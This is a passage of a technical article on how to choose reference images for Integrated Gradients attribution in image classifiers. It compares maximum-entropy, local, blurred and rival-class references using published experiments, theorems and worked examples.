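$$x' = \arg\max_{x} H(p(x)), \qquad H(p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c ,$$

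where $p(x)$ is the list of class probabilities. The entropy $H$ is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, $\log C$, when all classes are equally likely. Gradient ascent on the pixels finds such an image once for each classifier, and the same image then serves for every input. Tan also tries a simpler version in which all pixels must have the same value.

This definition doesn't depend on how the software encodes a picture. If an engineer adds 0.5 to every pixel value and adjusts the network's first layer to compensate, the classifier behaves as before. The maximum-entropy image shifts by 0.5 with the data and so remains the same picture, but an all-zero reference becomes a different one.

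To test the idea, Tan made small artificial datasets in which only certain features determined the label, so the correct attributions were known. IG's attributions were closest to the correct ones when the reference was near the point of highest entropy. The correct attributions for MNIST are not known, so Tan compared the maps with a weighted vote of 17 attribution methods, including IG. The best single pixel value was again near the entropy maximum. When a network's maximum was far from zero, the best value moved towards it. For some of the networks, the maximum was close to zero, which may be why an all-zero reference often works.

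The comparison with other references is less convincing. Tan's ablation test replaces the highest-ranked pixels with those of the maximum-entropy image and measures how undecided the classifier becomes. Higher scores are better. (The MNIST images were rescaled, so zero is a dark grey there.)

| Map | MNIST, fully connected network | MNIST, convolutional network | CIFAR10, ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|---|
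| Random ranking | 0.010 | 0.160 | 0.322 |
| IG from zero | 0.272 | 0.531 | 0.383 |
| IG from black | 0.250 | 0.504 | 0.381 |
| IG from Gaussian noise | 0.274 | 0.493 | 0.451 |
| IG from maximum entropy, one pixel value | 0.277 | 0.542 | 0.390 |
| IG from maximum entropy, any image | 0.321 | 0.511 | 0.445 |

The test uses the same image and the same quantity as the method, which should give the maximum-entropy reference an advantage. But Gaussian noise narrowly beat it on CIFAR10, and on the convolutional network the unrestricted version did worse than zero. The reference also mattered much less than the choice of method. On the fully connected network, one variant of layer-wise relevance propagation scored 1.283, about four times the best IG score.

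Asking for an undecided classifier doesn't settle on one image, either. The fruit classifier is completely undecided both at black and at the midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$. Take the apple score minus the orange score as the output. From black, all 4 points go to redness ($c$). From the midpoint, roundness ($r$) gets 1 point and redness gets 3:

$$\mathrm{IG}_r = 0.5\int_0^1 4\alpha\, d\alpha = 1, \qquad \mathrm{IG}_c = 0.5\int_0^1 (4 + 4\alpha)\, d\alpha = 3 .$$

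Two equally neutral references lead to different conclusions about whether roundness matters. A picture with thousands of pixels could have many such references, and gradient ascent returns whichever one it happens to reach.

### FRInGe and the neutral prediction

*FRInGe*, from May 2026, starts with a neutral prediction and lets the image follow from it. The target is a list of equal probabilities, $q = (1/C, \dots, 1/C)$. The method has three steps:

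1. Take the square roots of the input's class probabilities $p$ and of $q$. The squares of these numbers sum to 1, so both lists are points on a sphere. Mark evenly spaced waypoints on the shortest arc between them, $$s(\alpha) = \frac{\sin((1-\alpha)\theta)\sqrt{p} + \sin(\alpha\theta)\sqrt{q}}{\sin\theta}, \qquad \theta = \arccos \sum_c \sqrt{p_c\, q_c} .$$
2. Starting from the input, change the pixels step by step so that the prediction follows the waypoints. Limits on each step keep the prediction and the pixels from jumping, and two penalties discourage speckled changes.
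3. Multiply each pixel's change by the gradient of the predicted class's logit, add up the products, and reverse the sign so that the map runs from the final image to the input.

The reference is the image where the search stops, and its prediction is often far from neutral. For ResNet-50, the average gap from equal probabilities was 2.435 even without the limit on pixel changes. This gap equals $\log C - H$, where $C$ is the number of classes and $H$ is the entropy of the prediction. With 1,000 classes, the average entropy was therefore about $6.91 - 2.435 = 4.47$, the same as for an even split among 88 classes. On ResNet-18 the gap was only 0.148. The limit on pixel changes, which the finished method includes, tended to widen the gap. Completeness still holds approximately, but relative to the image the search reached rather than a neutral one.

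A classifier can also become undecided while the object is still visible. In one example without the smoothness penalties and the special geometry, the prediction became much less certain but the images still looked like the original, so the objection to adversarial references applies again. The smoothness penalties made the changes more coherent and improved three of the four main scores on all six ImageNet networks tested. But every version in that comparison aimed for equal probabilities, so the comparison can't show how much the neutral target contributed.

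The table compares FRInGe and its faster variant, FRInGe-B, with IG and with Blur IG, which gradually blurs the picture instead of fading it. "Matched insertion" adds the highest-ranked pixels first and checks whether the classifier's confidence grows in step with the attribution added. The first figure in each pair is for ResNet-18 and the second is for Inception-v3.

| Score | FRInGe | FRInGe-B | IG | Blur IG |
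|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matched insertion (higher is better) | 0.597 / 0.761 | 0.601 / 0.743 | 0.443 / 0.673 | 0.577 / 0.735 |
| Insertion (higher is better) | 0.492 / 0.709 | 0.541 / 0.723 | 0.415 / 0.647 | 0.563 / 0.758 |
| Deletion (lower is better) | 0.130 / 0.240 | 0.095 / 0.208 | 0.178 / 0.271 | 0.096 / 0.174 |

FRInGe beat all ten existing methods on matched insertion for five of the six networks. Blur IG did best on ordinary insertion and deletion, possibly because these tests also blur the picture. FRInGe took 44 to 319 seconds per image on a modern graphics processor, about 5 to 22 times as long as IG with 300 steps.

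The faster variant, FRInGe-B, gives up part of the neutrality. It treats all the other classes as one and only requires the explained class's probability to fall to $1/C$. That probability is still near zero, but the rest could all go to a single other class, so the classifier no longer has to be undecided. FRInGe-B nevertheless did better than FRInGe on insertion and deletion for five of the six networks. The two versions were tuned separately and follow different paths, so this isn't a clean test, but it gives no sign that neutrality among the other classes helps.

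### Weak dependence

One objection to using black images, neutral images or oranges as references is that the path collects gradients far from the input. A ReLU network has the form $f(x) = w \cdot x + b$ within each of its linear pieces. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, call a map weakly dependent on the input if it depends only on the $w$ and $b$ of the piece that contains the input. Such a map is the same for any two inputs in the same piece. The plain gradient is weakly dependent because it equals $w$.

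IG doesn't, as their example shows:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \begin{cases} x_1 + 3x_2 & \text{if both are at most } 1 \\ 3x_1 + x_2 & \text{if both are above } 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

From the reference $(0,0)$, IG gives $(2.5, 3.5)$ at the input $(1.5, 1.5)$, $(4, 4)$ at $(2, 2)$ and $(10, 6)$ at $(4, 4)$. All three inputs lie in the second piece, where $x_1$ has three times the weight of $x_2$, yet IG ranks $x_2$ higher at the first input, gives them equal attributions at the second, and ranks $x_1$ higher only at the third. This happens because each path starts in the first piece, where $x_2$ has three times the weight of $x_1$, and a smaller share of the path lies in that piece when the input is farther from the reference.

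Srinivas and Fleuret prove that no map can always have both weak dependence and completeness. A linear piece has one weight per pixel plus the constant $b$, while a map has only one number per pixel, so different pieces can produce the same map, which then can't account for both outputs. Their solution also gives scores to the constants inside the network. They note an exception when the input and the reference share a piece, because $b$ cancels, but they regard it as a corner case.

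I don't think the example shows that IG is wrong. At $(1.5, 1.5)$ the output is 6, and 4 of that accumulates before the path reaches $(1, 1)$, with $x_2$ contributing 3. The attributions correctly divide the whole rise from zero, while the weights 3 and 1 correctly describe the effect of a small change at the input. Srinivas and Fleuret themselves treat these as two reasonable notions of importance, one global and one local.

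### Local Path Integration

*Local Path Integration for Attribution* builds a method on the exception. Nobody can easily list the pieces of a large network, so the method uses similar outputs as a substitute:

1. Run the training images through the classifier and record their logits.
2. Group the images into clusters with similar logits.
3. Divide each cluster again and keep one representative image per subgroup, weighted by the subgroup's size.
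4. Find the input's cluster and average IG over reference images drawn from its representatives.

The experiments used nine clusters for VGG-16 and seven for ResNet-34. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so an average cluster holds the equivalent of 111 or 143 classes. Most of the 20 references for an input therefore probably show another class, perhaps a related one. They may lie outside the input's decision region, which is far larger than a linear piece. In practice, the method resembles Expected Gradients with the least similar images left out.

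IG wouldn't have weak dependence in the strict sense even if the reference were in the same piece as the input, because it would then equal $w_i(x_i - x'_i)$, which still contains the difference factor. In the last example, the input $(4, 4)$ and the reference $(3.5, 2)$ are in the same piece, but the attributions are $(1.5, 2)$, so $x_2$ gets the larger attribution despite having a third of the weight. The proof in *Local Path Integration for Attribution* drops the difference factor, although the method's formula includes it.

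The table gives the results on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images.

| Method | Insertion, VGG-16 | Insertion, ResNet-34 | Deletion, VGG-16 | Deletion, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.227 | 0.355 | 0.227 | 0.356 |
| Plain gradient | 0.418 | 0.487 | 0.204 | 0.175 |
| IG from black | 0.425 | 0.489 | 0.222 | 0.425 |
| Expected Gradients | 0.443 | 0.526 | 0.180 | 0.259 |
| AGI, one class | 0.484 | 0.531 | 0.184 | 0.278 |
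| Local Path Integration | 0.487 | 0.547 | 0.175 | 0.257 |

Local Path Integration has the best score in three columns, but the plain gradient scores much better on deletion for ResNet-34. Expected Gradients is the most useful comparison because it also used 20 references with one random step each. Drawing the references from the input's cluster raised insertion by 0.044 and 0.021 and barely changed deletion. Local references also saved computation, since five of them did better than 20 ordinary ones on ResNet-34.

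Akhtar and Jalwana instead construct a local reference for each input. They blur the input, then adjust the blurred copy until its logits nearly match the input's, while keeping every pixel at least a set distance from its original value. On 2,500 ImageNet images, they measured the insertion score minus the deletion score. For ResNet-50, this difference was 0.371 for IG with a black reference and 0.531 for their method. Their method also discards some of the gradients along the path, but it reached only 0.381 when used with a black reference, so nearly all the gain came from the new reference.

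It is less clear which property of the reference helped. IG from the input's average colour scored 0.465, achieving more than half of the gain without matching logits. The minimum distance also prevents the zeros that a black reference gives to black pixels. Matching logits doesn't guarantee a shared piece, since different pieces can produce the same output.

The matching also has a drawback. If the input and the reference have almost the same score, completeness requires the attributions to sum to nearly zero, so large positive and negative values must cancel. Discarding gradients can also make the attributions miss this sum. In the saturation example, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$ at $x = 2$, every reference in the input's piece gives an attribution of exactly zero, which is the result IG was invented to avoid.

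### Disputes about the question and disputes of fact

In the fruit classifier, the reference for the ideal apple could be a slightly paler and less round apple, $(0.9, 0.9)$. The reference's apple score is already 3.24, so IG divides only the remaining 0.76 points, giving 0.38 to each feature. These attributions explain why one apple scores a little higher than the other, but almost nothing about why the classifier calls the fruit an apple. They could be useful to someone asking why a classifier is surer of one tumour than of a similar one.

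With a black reference, both features get equal credit for the apple score, and with an orange as the reference, only redness gets credit. No experiment can show which of the three maps is right, because all three correctly describe the same function. Cui and Fan propose judging an explanation by how much the sum of its attributions differs from the total they are supposed to explain. This test would detect a faulty calculation, but all three maps pass it.

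Each map can still mislead a user who wanted a different one. A user who concludes from the map made with the orange as the reference that roundness doesn't matter is wrong about the classifier, because an apple with no roundness scores 0. With a black reference and the apple score as the output, the map is the same whether the user wants to compare the apple with an orange or a pepper.

The user can instead specify the rival class through the output, by explaining the difference between the apple's score and the rival's. A neutral reference has an advantage here because all the classes tie at a maximum-entropy image. The score difference therefore starts at zero against every rival, and the attributions add up to the apple's actual lead. With the ideal orange as the reference, they added up to twice that lead. However, the neutral image doesn't hold the shared features fixed, so roundness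 still got 1 point when the midpoint was the reference.

Whether this works in a deep network has to be tested. Shih and colleagues found that maps from a black reference hardly changed with the rival class. But at a perfectly neutral image, every rival class has some probability, which falls along the path to a clearly classified input, so the maps might differ more. Repeating their comparison with a maximum-entropy reference would settle the question for a given classifier. One can also check whether a reference is neutral, as the FRInGe experiments did, or compare which ReLUs are active to see whether it shares the input's linear piece.

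The evidence conflicts on whether a reference may carry information about the input. Tan says it shouldn't, and tested a reference that gives each pixel the colour farthest from its own, which preserves the object's outline. Tan's results are inconsistent. On the fully connected MNIST network this reference scored 0.131, less than half the zero reference's score, but on CIFAR10 it scored 0.379, almost the same as the zero reference's 0.383. Akhtar and Jalwana's reference begins as a blurred copy of the input, yet it did best in their experiments, which used different tests from Tan's.

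## Tests of reference choice and the published guidance

Tan reached different conclusions about references from Akhtar and Jalwana, partly because they used different tests. A shared test would settle such disputes only if its ranking of references didn't depend on how the test was built. The rankings from the most common tests do depend on this, and the published advice on references also conflicts.

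### Removing the top-ranked pixels

In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels and colleagues used ablation tests to compare several kinds of reference on 1,000 photographs that Inception V4 had classified correctly. They replaced each removed pixel with either a mean value or its value in a blurred copy of the picture, then tracked how much of the correct class's logit remained. A faster fall meant a better ranking of the pixels.

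Training images and uniform noise did better as references than most of the alternatives. A blurred reference did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. Almost all the training images show other classes, but their good results are weak evidence for choosing a reference from another class, because uniform noise did about as well. The test may understate how well averages over many references can do, because every kind of reference got 500 samples and these averages converge more slowly than maps from a single colour.

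Removing one pixel has a limited effect because its neighbours usually reveal what was there. Sturmfels and colleagues therefore tried removing a growing box around each map's centre of mass. Maps from all the references then scored about the same, and only slightly better than a map of random noise. A random map's centre of mass falls near the middle of the image, where photographers tend to put the object, so its box often covers the object too.

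Some researchers reject ablation tests because images with pixels removed look unlike anything in the training set. Sturmfels and colleagues point out that IG also relies on unnatural images, since it takes gradients on blends of two images.

### When the replacement matches the reference

The blurred reference's good result on the blurring test raises a problem of circularity. A linear classifier, $f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i$, shows how it arises. Suppose the test replaces pixel $i$ with the value $r_i$. Removing a set $K$ of pixels lowers the score by

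$$\sum_{i \in K} w_i (x_i - r_i).$$

Each term equals the attribution IG gives pixel $i$ when $r$ is the reference. Ranking the pixels by these attributions therefore produces the largest possible drop at every step, and no other reference can do better.

The replacement colour can reverse the correct order of the pixels. Suppose two pixels have weights 1 and 2 and values 0.9 and 0.6. Turning them black lowers the score by 0.9 and 1.2, so the pixel with the larger weight should rank first. Turning them mid-grey, at 0.5, lowers the score by 0.4 and 0.2, so that pixel should rank second. The test therefore favours a reference that matches the replacement colour.

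Deep networks aren't linear, so a matching reference isn't guaranteed to do best on them. Sturmfels and colleagues asked whether noise references would do better if the test replaced pixels with noise, and whether training images would do better if it replaced the image with another image. They left both experiments for later. The pixel-swapping test comes close to the second, and it favours maps made from the paired image.

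It is sometimes reasonable for the test to match the reference. Someone who wants to know what distinguishes an apple from an orange, for example, should replace apple pixels with orange ones. The test can then compare how well attribution methods answer that question, but it can't show that the question was the right one. A fairer way to compare references would be to test each one with every kind of replacement, as Sturmfels and colleagues suggest. The results would be most informative where the reference and the replacement don't match.

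### A control experiment on medical scans

Geiger and colleagues checked the ablation test itself in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods*. They took the maps made with a black reference and deleted all attribution outside the doctors' outline of the disease. If medically sensible maps do well on the test, these edited maps should score well.

The edited maps didn't score well. Geiger and colleagues write in the main text that the maps failed to give low curves on any of the three datasets. In the appendix, they make the weaker claim that these maps weren't consistently among the best, particularly when the test removed the top-ranked pixels.

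The results also changed with the replacement value. Geiger and colleagues tried the image's mean, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest pixels, and the average of all healthy training scans at the same position. They had no way to tell which was neutral.

They give two possible reasons for the failure. The classifier may use evidence outside the outline, or the altered scans may affect its output for reasons unrelated to the disease. Their control can't distinguish between these explanations, so they set ablation tests aside.

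A third explanation is that the edited maps ranked pixels poorly inside the outline. They still used a black reference, which is a poor choice for the dark signs of a failed swallow or a collapsed lung, and deleting the attribution outside the outline can't correct the ranking inside it. The remaining pixels are also tied at zero after the test removes every highlighted pixel, so their order is arbitrary. Repeating the control with attributions from a healthy reference would show how much the black reference contributed to the failure.

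### A cue planted in the corner

Comparing maps with human outlines avoids the replacement problem but assumes that the classifier looks where people look. Sturmfels and colleagues show how badly this can go wrong using a version of MNIST with a small patch in the top left corner. The brightness of the patch gives away the digit:

$$\text{brightness} = 255 \times \frac{y}{9},$$

where $y$ is the digit. A network trained on these images reached over 99% accuracy. Removing the patch showed that it relied heavily on the corner. A simple edge detector produced maps that traced the digits neatly and looked more sensible than the maps from Expected Gradients. But Expected Gradients highlighted the corner, which was the correct answer.

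A planted cue like this can test references without favouring a particular replacement. For a 0, the patch has a brightness of 0, so IG from a black image must give it no attribution. In a real 6 from the same dataset, the patch has a brightness of 170, so the patch can receive attribution when that 6 is the reference. A generated 6 that keeps the patch from the 0 again leaves it with no attribution. On this test, a real image of another class therefore does better than either a black image or a generated image closely matched to the input. However, the test measures only how well a reference reveals a shortcut, and a reference that does this well may still clutter the map with irrelevant differences.

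### The same references on three paths

The best reference can change with the path, even when the test stays the same. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares the same three references on three paths: the straight line, its own coarse-to-fine path (Spectral IG) and the path of Guided IG, which first changes the pixels with the smallest gradients. The scores are DiffID values, the insertion score minus the deletion score, where higher is better.

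| Path | Black | Average colour | Blurred copy | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line (IG) | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 | 0.147 |
| Guided IG | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 | 0.078 |
| Spectral IG | 0.345 | 0.325 | 0.314 | 0.032 |

The blurred copy is the best reference for IG but the worst for Spectral IG, and the average colour is best for Guided IG. A researcher who tested only one of these methods could therefore recommend any of the three references, depending on the method.

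The reference also affects which method looks better. Spectral IG leads ordinary IG by 0.189 with a black reference, but by only 0.010 with a blurred copy. With the average colour as the reference, Guided IG narrowly beats Spectral IG. The paper's main comparison uses the customary black reference for IG, so part of IG's poor result there comes from the reference.

These three references are altered copies or plain colours, and none is an image of another class. The paper's main results, however, include two methods, AGI and IG2, that move the input towards other classes. Each cell below lists DiffID for ResNet18, VGG16 and InceptionV3.

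| Dataset | IG from black | AGI | IG2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.379 / 0.526 / 0.344 | 0.279 / 0.445 / 0.338 | 0.382 / 0.606 / 0.427 |
| Flower species | 0.177 / 0.318 / 0.255 | 0.014 / 0.141 / 0.079 | 0.019 / 0.219 / 0.082 |
| ImageNet | 0.159 / 0.240 / 0.192 | 0.164 / 0.226 / 0.217 | 0.182 / 0.305 / 0.257 |

IG2 beats IG on every network for pets and ImageNet but loses to it on every network for flowers. AGI loses to IG in seven of the nine comparisons. Both methods change the path as well as the reference, so the table can't show which change mattered. It does show that an advantage on one set of photographs may not carry over to another, even when both involve separating similar species or breeds.

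Another weakness of pixel-removal tests is that the shape of the removed area can reveal the class. For example, a bird-shaped hole suggests a bird. The Spectral IG paper also uses a test called ROAD, which fills the holes in a way designed to reduce this leak. Spectral IG still ranked first, but that experiment compared methods rather than references.

### What a complete map can't reveal

A better test wouldn't remove every problem, because users can't answer some questions from the attribution map. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider a user who wants to know how the classifier would respond to small changes in one feature, up to $\delta$ from its current value. The user looks at the attribution and guesses, for example, whether raising the feature would raise or lower the score.

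Bilodeau and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis test. Specificity is the chance of accepting a hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the chance of rejecting it when the alternative is true. Both figures are for the worst case among all the models that the user considers possible. The main theorem states that

$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Flipping a coin gives 0.5 for both, which already reaches this limit. No rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better result.

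The theorem applies to attribution methods, such as IG, that satisfy completeness and a form of linearity. Under this form of linearity, if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. The theorem also requires that the set of possible models be rich enough, which is true of ordinary ReLU networks, and that the reference's value for the feature lie outside the range of changes the user asks about.

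A model with one feature makes the reason clear. Let the input be 1, the reference 0, and $\delta = 0.2$. Here are three possible models:

- The score rises steadily from 0 at the reference to 1 at the input, and keeps rising.
- The score rises to 1.2 when the feature reaches 0.8, then falls, passing through 1 at the input.
- The score rises to 1 when the feature reaches 0.8, then stays flat.

The attribution is 1 in all three cases, because completeness fixes it at $f(1) - f(0)$. Yet a small increase in the feature would raise the score, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on the case. The proof constructs similar pairs of models for any two behaviours that the user wants to tell apart.

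Choosing a reference from another class doesn't avoid this result. A black image, an orange and a healthy scan all meet the condition at any pixel where they differ enough from the input. The condition fails where the reference matches the input, but the attribution there is always zero and therefore uninformative. The theorem may also not cover adversarial references, because they lie so close to the input. It is unclear whether their maps are reliable over the larger changes a user might care about.

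Bilodeau and colleagues also study averages over a simple family of models, since the worst case may seem too pessimistic. In one example from this family, the model is $f(x) = ax^2 - x$, where $a$ is drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the input is 1. The slope at the input is $2a - 1$. With half the references at $-0.8$ and half at $0.8$, the average attribution is $0.36a - 1$. The slope and the average attribution have opposite signs when $a$ is between 0.5 and about 2.78, which happens 31% of the time.

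Bilodeau and colleagues give an error rate of 25% to 50% for this family. That range fits references spread evenly around zero, but it doesn't hold for every reference that meets their stated condition. With a single reference at 0.8, the attribution is $0.36a - 0.2$, and its sign is wrong only about 2% of the time. A reference on the same side of the model's curve as the input can therefore be much more informative, though a user can't tell from the map alone whether the reference is on that side.

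The researchers trained ten networks on each real dataset, took 20 test examples and, for images, sampled ten pixels. They moved each pixel by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the network's response. Neither IG nor SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over combinations of the other features, did much better than guessing. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did better on simple tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

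This test is hard for single pixels because changing one usually barely changes the score, and few people ask about just one pixel. But the theorem also extends to groups of features, so it covers questions such as whether darkening a bird's wing would change the label. The reliable way to find out is to darken the wing and run the classifier again. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend repeated evaluations like this once the user has defined exactly what they want to learn.

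Sarpong and Commey misstate the theorem when they describe the paper as proving that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. IG satisfies both completeness and linearity. The problem arises when someone uses its attributions to predict what a change to the image would do.

### Where the published advice conflicts

Sturmfels and colleagues compare many references but decline to name a best one. In their view, each reference reflects an assumption about what it means for a pixel to be missing. Users have to decide which assumption suits their data.

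Cui and Fan say users should choose the reference from the input alone and ignore the classifier's score for it. This contradicts the rule in the original IG paper that the reference should have a score near zero. They say any image can be used if the user reads the map as an explanation of the difference between two images, but they recommend black for explaining one image on its own.

Their objection to the near-zero rule concerns object detectors, whose outputs include the coordinates of a box. A coordinate of zero marks the edge of the picture, so it doesn't mean the object is absent. The rule works better for classifiers because their output probabilities make near-zero scores easy to find.

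The argument is sound for coordinates but too strong for classifiers. A reference chosen without looking at the score may have almost the same score as the input, like the slightly paler apple in the fruit example. The map would then explain almost nothing about the label. Cui and Fan require users to treat the change in output as what the map explains, which would expose the problem, but only after the user has computed the map.

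They also draw attention to references that users don't know they have. A common shortcut multiplies each pixel's value by its gradient at the input:

$$x_i \times \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}.$$

This is IG with a black reference and a single step. Methods that work on a network's inner features often use zeros as the reference features, even though there may be no known image that produces them. Cui and Fan instead choose a reference image first and pass it through the early layers to get the reference features.

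Geiger and colleagues set stricter conditions for medical images. They require the reference to be realistic, which rules out the black image that Cui and Fan recommend as a default. The two groups disagree partly because Cui and Fan want a general description of the input, while Geiger and colleagues want to isolate a disease.

In their survey, Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to disclose their choices rather than making a single recommendation. They describe attribution methods through five choices: what it means for a feature to be absent, the reference, the path, the way of altering inputs, and the quantity a method passes back through the network. Not every method needs all five. They also propose a ten-item reporting checklist. They reason that every attribution method makes assumptions, so a map means little unless researchers state them.

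Of the published advice, disclosing the reference fits the test results best. It lets a reader see why two maps differ, though it doesn't help a user pick a reference. Sarpong and Commey cite earlier work that compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between explanations of the same prediction.

### A procedure for choosing a reference

The steps below combine published advice with inferences from the experiments and the worked examples.

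1. Write down the question in full. This step follows *The Explanation Game*, and Bilodeau and colleagues likewise ask users to define the task first.
2. If the question is a comparison, name the rival class. Shih and colleagues recommend this for one-vs-one explanations. For a misclassified image, the correct class is usually the most useful rival.
3. Match the output to the question. Shih and colleagues use the score difference between the two classes. Using logits for it is an inferred refinement: their difference equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, so changes in a third class's logit don't affect it.
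4. Check the reference's class, realism and distance from the input. These checks come from Shih and colleagues and from Geiger and colleagues. It also helps to look at which parts of the two images match. This last check is an inference from the difference factor in IG.
5. Plot the scores along the path and confirm that the attributions add up to the change in output. Sturmfels and colleagues do both, and suggest judging any gap against the size of the output. Plotting the rival and the highest-scoring third class as well is an inferred addition. If a third class wins for much of the path, many of the gradients come from images that the classifier assigns to neither of the classes in question.
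6. Repeat the calculation with several references from the rival class, including one with a different background, and with a neutral reference. Using several references follows Expected Gradients and keeping the individual maps follows *The Explanation Game*, while the changed background and the neutral comparison are inferences from the fruit classifier.
7. Change the highlighted region in the input and run the classifier again. This follows the advice of Bilodeau and colleagues.
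8. Report the output, the path, every reference and how much the maps varied. Sarpong and Commey ask for the underlying choices. Publishing the reference images with their class scores is an inferred addition that would let readers check whether a reference was neutral or belonged to the rival class.

Repetitions matter most when the references are real images. In Geiger and colleagues' tests on chest X-rays, 94% of the attribution fell outside the disease outline with a single random healthy scan as the reference, compared with 92% for maps averaged over 50 healthy scans. With generated versions of the same patient's scan, averaging over 50 changed this share by at most two percentage points on any of their datasets. Maps with similar scores can still differ, so a few repeats are worthwhile even then.

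### An example with two woodpeckers

The downy and hairy woodpeckers of North America have almost the same plumage, but the hairy woodpecker has a longer bill relative to its head. Suppose a classifier is given a photo of a hairy woodpecker at a garden feeder and labels it "downy", with a probability of 0.70 for "downy" and 0.25 for "hairy". The bird has turned towards the camera, which makes its bill look short. The numbers in this example are invented.

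The question is why the classifier chose downy over hairy, so the output is the downy logit minus the hairy logit. At the input this equals

$$\ln\frac{0.70}{0.25} \approx 1.03.$$

The first reference is a copy of the photograph with a longer bill. The classifier gives it 0.35 for downy and 0.60 for hairy, a difference of $-0.54$ in log probability. The attributions therefore add up to 1.57, and all of them fall where the edit lengthened the bill. In the input, those pixels show only background, so the map marks the absence of a long bill.

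The edited copy kept the feeder, so the feeder couldn't receive any attribution, and this map could wrongly persuade the user that the bill explains the whole mistake. A second reference has the longer bill and replaces the feeder with a tree trunk. The classifier gives this reference 0.04 for downy and 0.80 for hairy. The difference is $-3.00$, so the total attribution rises to 4.03. If the two effects simply add, 1.57 points come from the bill and the other 2.46 from the background.

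A plot of the scores along the second path might show a third species scoring highest halfway, where the trunk and the feeder overlap in the blended image. If so, the background's share would be less trustworthy. Copies with slightly shorter or longer bills would show how much the bill's share depends on the exact edit. With a neutral reference, for which the two species score equally, the attributions would add up to 1.03, the lead of "downy" over "hairy" in the image being explained. That map may also highlight plumage that the two species share.

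The direct check is to put the tree trunk into the original photograph and leave the bill alone. If the effects add, the difference falls from 1.03 to $-1.43$ and "hairy" overtakes "downy", even though the bird itself is unchanged. If the difference hardly changes, the background mattered only in combination with the longer bill, and the 2.46 points were a poor guide to what the classifier would do with this bird.
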